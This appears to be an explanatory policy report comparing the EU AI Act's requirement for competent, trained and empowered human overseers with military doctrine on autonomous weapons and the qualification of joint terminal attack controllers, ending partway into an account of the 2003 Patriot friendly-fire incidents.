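# Competence, Training and Authority of Human Overseers: Military Doctrine and the EU AI Act's Deployer Duty

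## What the AI Act and military policy ask of the people who oversee machines

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an automated system while it runs and can correct it, disregard its output or stop it. The European Union made this a legal duty in its 2024 AI Act, which sets obligations for the makers and users of AI systems according to the risk of each use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26(2) requires organisations that use certain systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but the Act does not define any of these four terms.

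Armed forces have worked on a similar problem for much longer. Military policy specifies who may operate or direct a weapon, how that person qualifies, which orders bind them and who can overrule them. It applies to soldiers, who live under military discipline, so an employer cannot simply copy it. But it is much more specific than the Act, so it is worth comparing with the four words the Act leaves undefined.

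### Roles under the Act, and an example

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A hospital or a city council can therefore be a deployer, but someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday is not one. The overseer is the individual the deployer assigns to watch the system. The Act uses "operator" for providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, while armed forces use it for the person who runs a weapon.

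The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift, that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must check before sale.

An imaginary logistics firm buys a system from a software company to help it hire warehouse and office staff. The system reads, scores and ranks job applications, and three recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, so the system is high-risk. The software company is the provider, the logistics firm is the deployer and the recruiters are the overseers. The applicants have no role in running the system, but Article 26(11) requires the firm to tell them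 that it is using a high-risk system. If current employees apply for a post through the same system, Article 26(7) also requires the firm to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

### Building for oversight and staffing it

Article 14 is about construction. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

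- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and failures;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output, that is, disregard, replace or reverse it;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe stop.

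For the recruiters, this might mean a score shown with its reasons, a control that moves a candidate up or down the list, and a way to switch the ranking off.

All of these features can exist in the software and make no difference to any applicant. A recruiter who has only a minute for each application, or who needs a manager's approval for every change to the order, may never use the controls. Even excellent recruiters have no basis for questioning a score if the software shows them only a number with no reasons. The Act addresses these failures through two separate duties, and neither company can discharge the other's. Article 14 obliges the software company to make oversight possible, and Article 26(2) obliges the logistics firm to supply people who can carry it out.

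Article 26(2) contains no measure of how much competence is "necessary". The most natural place to look for one is Article 14(4), which describes abilities of the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight. On this reading, a recruiter needs enough competence and training to interpret a score and notice when it looks wrong, enough authority to set it aside, and enough support to do both in working hours. This reading is an inference from how the two articles fit together and is not explicit in the Act. It does explain why the drafters listed authority and support next to competence, since a person who understands the system perfectly still cannot override it without permission or time. The Commission's short summary above the article reduces the four requirements to "competent human oversight". The Commission warns that its summaries have no binding force, and a firm that relied on this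 one would miss the requirements for training, authority and support.

Under Article 26(3), the duties in the first two paragraphs do not affect a deployer's other obligations under EU or national law, or its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. The logistics firm may therefore decide whether three recruiters share the work or one specialist does it, and whether the overseers work in the personnel department or elsewhere.

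Article 26(2) is better read as saying that a firm must provide capable overseers but may choose how. A firm might argue that its freedom to organise includes the freedom to spend very little on oversight, and the wording gives this some support, since the duty is "without prejudice to" that freedom. But Article 26(2) would then require nothing of anyone, and lawyers do not usually read one paragraph of an article in a way that deprives the previous one of effect. The Act also states the purpose of the freedom, which is to implement the provider's oversight measures. A firm could still defend a wide range of arrangements, and the Act does not rank them.

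Other duties in Article 26 affect the conditions in which the overseer works. The firm must follow the provider's instructions for use, make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The duty to suspend falls on the firm, and Article 26 leaves open whether a single recruiter may start a suspension. The Act backs its obligations with fines, and its separate provision on AI literacy also covers systems that are not high-risk.

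### What the Act leaves out, and when it applies

The AI Act does not bind an army in its use of weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, a military system that later serves a civilian purpose comes under the Act for that purpose. A civilian deployer, such as a recruiter, can treat military rules as a model or a warning, but a court would not hold the deployer to them.

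The civilian duties are not yet in force either. The oversight rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took force in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for those uses, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission page carried the wording on competence, training, authority and support in May 2026, before the amendment, so a firm drafting its procedures now should check that wording against the consolidated text.

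### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, is the fullest public counterpart among military texts. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that the directive "lays out requirements" and does not prohibit the development of any particular system, according to Breaking Defense.

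The requirements depend on how much a machine does by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The directive classes some autonomous weapons as operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

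The same drone can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the role that policy gives its operator. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The company says the drone can fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to engage.

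The central standard for all these weapons is that their design must allow the people who command and operate them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Just Security found no formal or agreed definition anywhere else. The term is deliberately vague. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. A missile-defence crew with seconds to react, for example, cannot deliberate as long as a crew planning a strike over several days. The standard therefore does not require constant control of the weapon, and campaigners who want "meaningful human control" consider it too weak. It shares a weakness with Article 26(2), because someone must still judge how much is "appropriate" or "necessary".

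The directive surrounds the vague word with more requirements than the Act does. The first is a duty of care on individuals. Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders from higher authority on when and how to use force. An officer who orders a launch from a distant headquarters therefore owes the same care as the sergeant at the console. Article 26(2) of the Act places its obligation on the deployer as an organisation. It gives the recruiters no duty of their own and does not mention the manager who sets their targets.

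The directive also requires training and doctrine for each system. Doctrine is a force's official written account of how it fights, which guides commanders but leaves them room for judgment. Within the Department of Defense, the heads of the military departments, the commander of special operations and the directors of defence agencies must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, in doctrine and in the tactics and procedures for its use. They must also review that material periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. Combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, may use the weapons only in ways consistent with their testing, certification and operator training.

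Certain autonomous weapons need a further review by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, or being put into operational use. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgment. This is a stronger requirement than certifying that operators attended training, although it tests the whole arrangement rather than each individual. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack by engaging objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review and its associated approvals in cases of urgent military need, but the duty of care and the training requirements still apply.

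Most of the abilities in Article 14(4) have a military counterpart. A weapon's controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department also wants technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The exception is automation bias, where the Act is more demanding. The directive never mentions it, even though a crew under attack has good reason to trust the screen.

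A difference in scope also matters for the hiring example. Software that ranks candidates and leaves the decision to a person is more like software that recommends targets than like a missile. The directive covers only weapon systems, and it is least clear about the military task closest to the recruiters' own. It counts prioritising targets as a semi-autonomous function when a weapon system does it, but according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander would fall.

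### A policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The revised policy must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to the AI Act's idea of oversight, but the memorandum does not require any particular person to have that ability, and it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It also orders a training curriculum, within 120 days, on using AI systems and knowing their limits.

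The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the order as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. That seems right as a description of the general approach, but the White House's accountability clause is narrower. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not cover judgment about the use of force.

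Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if a quick revision compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security saw more promise in the revision and wanted the Pentagon to use it to tighten loose terms, such as the "specific target group" that an operator may select. If a drone swarm is sent after a particular formation of tanks and the formation scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers each tank they then hunt down.

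The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. News searches up to 2 December 2026 found no updated directive, but one may exist, because the Pentagon can revise a policy without announcing it. The latest report on its plans for autonomy, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), concerns a new headquarters for uncrewed systems and does not mention the directive. The memo Vincent obtained sets 4 December as the date for instructing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics, so the Pentagon is at least starting to decide which occupations this work belongs to. The 2023 text is the one to work from until a successor is published.

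The directive ties the use of AI in weapons to a department-wide strategy for responsible AI. Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, found 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors did not examine weapon crews, so their findings are not evidence that operators lack training, but they do show that a department can have a detailed written policy long before it has the staff to carry it out.

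A revised doctrine on targeting, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, may change the overseer's job more than the directive does. Targeting is the set of procedures by which American forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the public knows it through a Bloomberg account that NDTV carried in June. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. But other passages warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and remind commanders that they stay responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use.

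A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement concerns present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so both can be true, but they describe different work. An operator who initiates each strike has to make every decision, while an operator who monitors a machine that initiates strikes has to notice a wrong decision early enough to stop it. The logistics firm would make the same change if it let its ranking system send out the interview invitations and asked the recruiters to monitor it.

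## Competence: what an overseer must be able to do, and who certifies it

A person can know a lot about AI and still lack the skill to catch its mistakes in time. Suppose the logistics firm's system ranks a forklift driver with twelve years' experience near the bottom because the driver's CV has two columns and the software read only one. A recruiter with a certificate in machine learning may never scroll that far down. A colleague who has taken no course, but who always reads a few applications from the bottom and knows what a good driver's CV looks like, will probably spot the problem.

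The colleague has competence, the demonstrated ability to do the oversight task. The recruiter with the certificate has general knowledge of AI and also a qualification, which is a formal finding that someone meets a stated standard. Depending on that standard, a genuine qualification can have little to do with the job. General knowledge does help, since someone who knows that the software extracts text from a CV before scoring it has a reason to be suspicious of how it scores a two-column CV. But to find out whether its recruiters can catch bad rankings, a firm has to observe them doing the task.

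### What gives "necessary" its content

The AI Act sets no qualification for overseers. Article 26(2) names no examination, certificate or certifying body, so a firm has to work out from other texts what competence is "necessary".

The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do. Recital 73, which accompanies the provider's design duties, describes the overseer's role as making informed decisions about whether, when and how to intervene. Recital 91, which concerns deployers, adds that the necessary competence includes, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. The phrase "in particular" leaves room for other elements of competence, so the recital does not imply that a literacy course is enough for a firm's recruiters. Recruiters also need more than general knowledge to judge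 when to intervene in a ranking of forklift drivers.

The abilities listed in Article 14(4) are closer to the task, but they are the same for a recruiter and for someone who oversees a lift's safety system. The provider's instructions for use can be much more specific. Article 13 requires them to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the human oversight measures. If the provider warns that the software processes unusual CV layouts badly, checking those layouts is part of the recruiter's job, and on any sensible reading a recruiter who cannot do so lacks the necessary competence.

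Sometimes the provider does not know enough to write that warning. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements for providers into a checklist. They focused on hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model, and concluded that the company selling the hiring system may lack technical information about that model. The deployer then lacks it too, and may struggle to oversee the system. Their analysis is legal and technical and does not measure how often this happens, but it means a firm cannot rely on the instructions to list every fault its recruiters should look for.

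A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, may eventually help. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting it. Such standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the text was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish it in the last quarter of 2026.

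The draft's scope is a bigger limitation than its lateness. It covers Articles 12 to 14, which set requirements for the system and therefore for the provider, so it would help deployers indirectly at most. For example, it could specify what a screen must show an overseer without specifying how well the overseer must be able to read it.

The Commission has published plenty of guidance in 2026, but on other questions. Its drafts of 19 May help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. They followed a missed February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The drafts are not strictly binding, though Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) expects them to influence regulators. Human involvement has no effect on the classification, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains, so the logistics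 firm cannot take its ranking system out of the high-risk category by pointing out that three recruiters make the final choice. The firm's duty to ensure that the recruiters are competent follows from the classification, which applies however competent they are.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, cover Article 50 duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, rather than the competence of overseers. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces the Commission's list for 2026, which included guidelines on the practical duties of deployers. In June, the German engineering association VDE was still expecting the deployer guidelines, so a firm drafting a competence standard should first check whether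 they have come out.

It should not wait for them, though. Late standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, but as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the legislature chose fixed dates that do not depend on the publication of any standard. The duty to supply competent recruiters will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 even if nobody has defined competence by then.

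### A military qualification in detail

The joint terminal attack controller has one of the most closely specified oversight jobs in any armed force. The controller works from a forward position on the ground, directs aircraft attacking close to friendly troops, and clears pilots to release their weapons. The aircraft usually have human crews, so this is not oversight of AI. But the controller, like the recruiter, has to judge whether someone else's next action should go ahead, often with incomplete information, and a mistake can kill the troops the attack was meant to help.

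NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018) sets the alliance's minimum requirements, and each country adds its own rules. The NATO document distinguishes between "certified" and "qualified", which civilian employers tend to treat as the same thing. A certified controller has completed the initial requirements, and a qualified controller has also kept up the recurring training and evaluation. The American rules add a third term, "current", for a qualified controller who has no gaps in that recurring training. An employer whose only record is a course certificate from three years ago knows only that the employee was once certified in NATO's sense.

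Candidates must meet several conditions before they start. The US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) takes most of its candidates from two ground specialties, tactical air control and special tactics, where they must already have reached a set skill level. They must be eligible for a top-secret clearance and meet medical standards. The manual bars anyone who is dependent on drugs or alcohol, may not bear arms or has conscientious objector status. NATO also requires non-native speakers to hold a certificate in English. Once working, an American controller may not control within 12 hours of drinking alcohol, or with a physical or psychological condition that could make the work unsafe.

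To become certified under the NATO standard, a trainee must complete a nationally approved course, show proficiency in every task on a long list, carry out at least 12 successful controls under instructors and pass an evaluation. A control is one directed attack by a live or simulated aircraft on a ground target, and the aircraft does not have to release a weapon. At least six of the 12 must use live aircraft. The 12 must also include two at night, one with a laser marking the target and one with live or training munitions, among other categories, and a single control can count towards several of these. The instructor stands beside the trainee throughout and must be able to take over.

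NATO defines proficiency as doing the tasks "correctly, efficiently and repeatedly without assistance". The American programme adds a stage after the course to prepare new controllers to work without assistance. They have 180 days to complete further training at their units, including at least four full practice missions, and face their first full evaluation within 30 days of finishing. Commanders can extend the 180 days, but if a trainee uses up the extensions, they must consider removing the trainee from the specialty.

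A NATO controller then needs at least 12 successful controls in the previous 12 months, six of them with live aircraft, and can never go more than six months between controls. The US Air Force counts controls by category over six-month periods, and at least one control in each period must include an actual release of munitions. Its controllers may simulate their night and laser controls, but no more than 12 months may pass between unsimulated ones.

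The US Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Standardization and Evaluation Program* (2023) requires controllers to take a new evaluation at least every 18 months, consisting of a written examination and a mission. The examination is closed-book, with 50 questions and a pass mark of 80%. Evaluators draw the questions from a bank of at least 200, enough for four different papers. The mission tests 25 areas of performance and takes place in the air or in an approved simulator, but never in a simulator twice in a row. The controller fails if anyone has to help them to keep the mission from failing. Commanders can also order a no-notice evaluation, which the controller learns of only after normal preparation for a mission has begun.

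Under the NATO rules, a strong grade in one task cannot make up for a weak one in another. An "unqualified" grade in a single task fails the whole evaluation, and in the areas that NATO designates as critical, even the middle grade, "qualified minus", fails it. This is a sensible rule for any safety task, but most workplace courses average their marks instead.

NATO requires evaluators to have spent at least a year as a qualified controller and then at least a year as an instructor, and to keep both qualifications current. In the US Air Force, evaluators may not change a colleague's grade except to correct an administrative error, although the unit commander can approve a change to a contested grade or order a new evaluation. The evaluator often belongs to the controller's own unit, and the unit commander certifies the result, which limits the system's independence. Outside control is mostly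 over the standard itself, since headquarters maintains the criteria and the question bank.

Controllers who fall behind do not all face the same consequence.

| What has happened | NATO | US Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| One category, such as night controls, is out of date | An instructor supervises that category until the controller has made up the missing controls | A qualified controller who is current in that category supervises it |
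| A category has been out of date for more than six months | The same rule applies | A qualified controller supervises all controls |
| The controller has failed an evaluation | The controller works only under an instructor until passing a new one | The controller works only under an instructor until passing a new one |
| The lapse has reached about two years | The controller loses certification and needs approved refresher training | The controller repeats every task and the full set of recurring controls under an instructor |

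A controller whose laser practice has expired can therefore still direct a night attack alone, provided the night practice and the evaluation are up to date. The restriction applies only to the lapsed skill, so the unit does not lose the controller altogether.

The American and NATO systems both relax their rules in war. American controllers must be qualified and current when they deploy, but then count as current for the whole deployment. The US Air Force also allows no evaluations in combat zones. NATO lets a commander treat deployed controllers as qualified even if they cannot keep up the requirements, and any lapse takes effect when they come home. There are good practical reasons for these exceptions, since testing controllers during a battle is impractical, but they make qualification records least reliable during the most dangerous work.

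Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is much broader because it covers AI across defence rather than a single job. It puts into practice the ministry's principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs. The word "appropriately", like "appropriate" in the American directive, leaves the standard open, and a principle this broad cannot replace a task list written for one job.

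### A standard for the recruiters

Outside close air support, the form of the controller standard is more useful than its figures. The standard names a task, requires supervised practice and a test, and sets an expiry date on the result. The figures apply only to close air support, and completing twelve supervised rankings would not make someone a good overseer of hiring software.

The task has to be based on how the software works. Punzi and colleagues describe five stages in AI-assisted screening. The software extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, scores how similar they are and ranks the candidates, and a person then makes the final decision. Extraction is difficult because people lay out their CVs in many different ways. Scoring can also go wrong, for instance when a keyword-matching system misses a candidate who describes the same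 work in other words. A recruiter can see both kinds of error by comparing the application with its score.

For the logistics firm, a short standard might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and the firm would have to try them out.

1. **Entry.** The recruiter has already filled this kind of post without the ranking system.
2. **Knowledge.** Without notes, the recruiter explains what the score measures, which kinds of application the provider's instructions describe as unreliable, and how to set a score aside.
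3. **Detection.** The recruiter reviews 50 past applications with their scores. The evaluator has planted errors in ten of them. The recruiter finds at least eight and changes no more than four of the 40 sound scores.
4. **Action.** In the software itself, and without help, the recruiter moves a candidate, records the reason and reports a repeated fault to the person who can suspend the system.
5. **Evaluation.** The evaluator has passed the same test and does not manage the recruiter. Failing any part means failing the test.
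6. **Currency.** The recruiter repeats the detection test with new applications every six months, and also when the provider changes the model or the firm uses it for a new kind of post. Until a recruiter with an expired test passes again, a qualified colleague checks that recruiter's work on the posts concerned.

The limit on wrong changes in the third item is easy to leave out, but the test doesn't work without it, because a recruiter who distrusts the software and changes every score will find all ten errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in its framework for human oversight, where the most demanding form of effectiveness requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and rely on the system when it works well.

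Ten planted errors are also too few to judge one person confidently. If all the errors are equally hard to find, a recruiter who catches 70% of them in the long run has a 38% chance of finding at least eight out of ten, while one who catches 90% has a 93% chance. With 30 planted errors and a pass mark of 24, the weaker recruiter's chance of passing falls to 16% and the stronger one's rises to 97%. The firm could spread the 30 over three sittings in the recruiter's first few months and have a colleague check the recruiter's work until the last sitting.

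A harder problem is deciding what counts as an error. A CV that the software only half read is clearly an error, but whether a warehouse supervisor from another industry should rank seventh or twentieth is a matter of opinion. If the firm's most experienced recruiter writes the answers, the test will reward agreement with that person, including with their prejudices. The military standard addresses a version of this problem by defining a successful control as one that follows the agreed procedure and meets the ground commander's intent. The firm can do something similar by planting mostly factual errors and having two people who have not seen the scores agree on the rest.

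The firm can also use the results to check its screen and training. American units must look for patterns in their evaluations and, when many controllers miss the same examination question, consider whether the question is at fault. If all three recruiters miss the same planted error, the screen or the training is probably the cause, and making them repeat the test would achieve very little.

### One certificate, or a standard for each deployer

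The main argument for a civilian certificate is that a firm which writes, sets and marks its own test has a reason to make it easy. Applicants never see the test, and two firms with the same software could declare their recruiters competent on completely different evidence. A small firm whose three recruiters have just started using a system also has no one who has mastered it and could evaluate the others, let alone someone with the two years' experience that NATO requires.

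Separate organisations can agree on a common qualification, as NATO members have done. They undertake to accept any controller who meets the standard as authorised to direct attacks, whichever country trained that controller. This is valuable because the pilot and the controller may never have met. Most recruiters, by contrast, work for one employer with one system, so a qualification that other employers recognise matters to them mainly when they change jobs.

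The diversity of high-risk uses is a much more serious objection. Annex III alone includes recruitment, education and the courts, and the regulated products include medical devices and toys. The people who oversee these systems have little in common except general knowledge of AI. A certificate that covered them all would have to test that general knowledge, which is the least useful part of competence, and firms could then buy proof of it.

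Oversight jobs differ even around a single system. Gaube and colleagues describe three for software that checks brain scans for bleeding. One radiologist corrects the report on an individual patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the software's performance. They argue that knowledge and skills must fit the oversight task, and each of these tasks needs a different test. Their paper presents a framework from a research seminar rather than experimental results, and they list who is qualified to oversee AI as an open question. The research therefore gives a certifying body little on which to base a standard yet.

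A certificate could also go out of date quickly. The US Air Force reviews its question bank every year, which is reasonable for a job whose procedures change slowly. But a provider might replace the model in a hiring system several times between reviews, and each new version could make different mistakes.

A general certificate for AI overseers would therefore be a poor idea, at least for now, but deployers need not decide everything themselves. The armed forces divide the work. NATO sets the tasks, the minimum practice, the experience an evaluator needs and the expiry dates. Countries run their own courses, and operational commanders may require extra training before a deployment. The same division could work for civilian uses that are similar across many deployers, such as ranking job applications. The Commission's guidelines or an industry body could set the form of the test, including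 planted errors, a limit on wrong changes, an evaluator from outside the line of management and an expiry date. Each firm would then supply the job applications used in the test.

Industry bodies could also lend evaluators to small firms. NATO allows contractors to evaluate controllers, but only serving military evaluators may evaluate those contractors, which prevents commercial evaluators from approving one another. A market in civilian evaluators would need a similar safeguard, and the Act does not provide one.

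The provider is the obvious source of test cases because it knows best where its system tends to fail. It could include a detection test in the instructions for use, which would give the test some legal force because deployers must follow those instructions. However, a provider has little reason to advertise its product's most common mistakes and may prefer a test that every customer's staff can pass, so the firm should add its own cases. It has to keep the system's logs anyway, and the scores its recruiters have already corrected would make the best cases.

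## Training: what it covers and what it changes

Training can teach an overseer to operate a system or to recognize when its output is wrong. A recruiter who operates ranking software needs to know how to open the list, read a score, move a candidate and record a reason. To catch the software's mistakes, the recruiter needs to know where it tends to fail, check those places, and tell an error from a surprising but correct result. When the logistics firm buys its system, the software company will probably offer a session on how to operate it. The company's trainers know the menus well and have little reason to dwell on the two-column CVs that the software cannot read.

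Practice at running a system can even make it harder for trainees to doubt its output. The software handles most cases in a normal training session correctly, so trainees learn from experience that agreeing with it works.

Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, so a recruiter who could pass the firm's detection test without preparation would still need training under the Act's wording.

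### What Article 26(2) adds to AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act sets a more general training duty, on AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

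The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty in July 2026. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July, under which organisations need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Recital 8 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change by citing stakeholder reports that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and data indicating an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

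The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2). The consolidated version in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same wording on competence, training, authority and support as the Commission's page had in May.

| | Article 4 before the Omnibus | Article 4 now | Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems only |
| People | Staff and others who operate AI for the organisation | The same | The people assigned to oversight |
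| What the deployer owes | Measures to ensure sufficient literacy, to its best extent | Measures to support the development of literacy | Overseers who have the necessary competence and training |
| Applies from | February 2025 | July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other Annex III uses |

The third row matters most. Article 4 now requires an effort, and an online course for all staff might well satisfy it. Article 26(2) is about the person who actually oversees the system. If one of the three recruiters learned nothing from the course, the firm may still have complied with Article 4, but it should not assign that recruiter to oversight.

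The new sentence about not guaranteeing any individual's literacy does not seem to protect a firm under Article 26(2), because it begins with "This obligation" and is in Article 4. Under Recital 91, adequate AI literacy is also still part of an overseer's competence. The legislature has therefore lowered the standard for staff in general but not for overseers. Until December 2027, though, only the weaker duty applies to the recruiters, so the firm could use its ranking system for more than a year without teaching them to question it.

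### What states have promised to teach

International texts on military AI describe the content of training in more detail than the Act does, although none is binding. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have since endorsed it. Endorsing states undertake to train both the personnel who use military AI and those who approve its use. The training should help them understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration goes further on automation bias than the 2023 American directive.

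The United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 its group of governmental experts concluded that human operators must have adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later draft of elements for a possible agreement, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), says that states should provide guidance, training and instructions to the operators of these weapons and to those in the responsible chain of command. The training should cover the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". A separate clause calls for measures against automation bias but does not list training among them.

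At consultations on the draft in January 2026, a few participants wanted it to require new training when a system changes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. They pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously.

The December wording is not final. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft of 5 June 2026 and a final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in a UN transcript. Some of the language on human control changed during drafting. In another UN transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because it made clear that humans exercise the control.

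States considered the text at the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and one objection is enough to block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The training clauses are therefore recommendations and will probably remain so until at least 2028.

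All of these texts assume that training improves an operator's judgment. Two military accidents show why that depends on what the training teaches.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them partly by how they fly, and its launchers fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier decides whether to fire at a target the computer has identified. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a soldier stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

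The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence because they believed a missile was coming straight at them.

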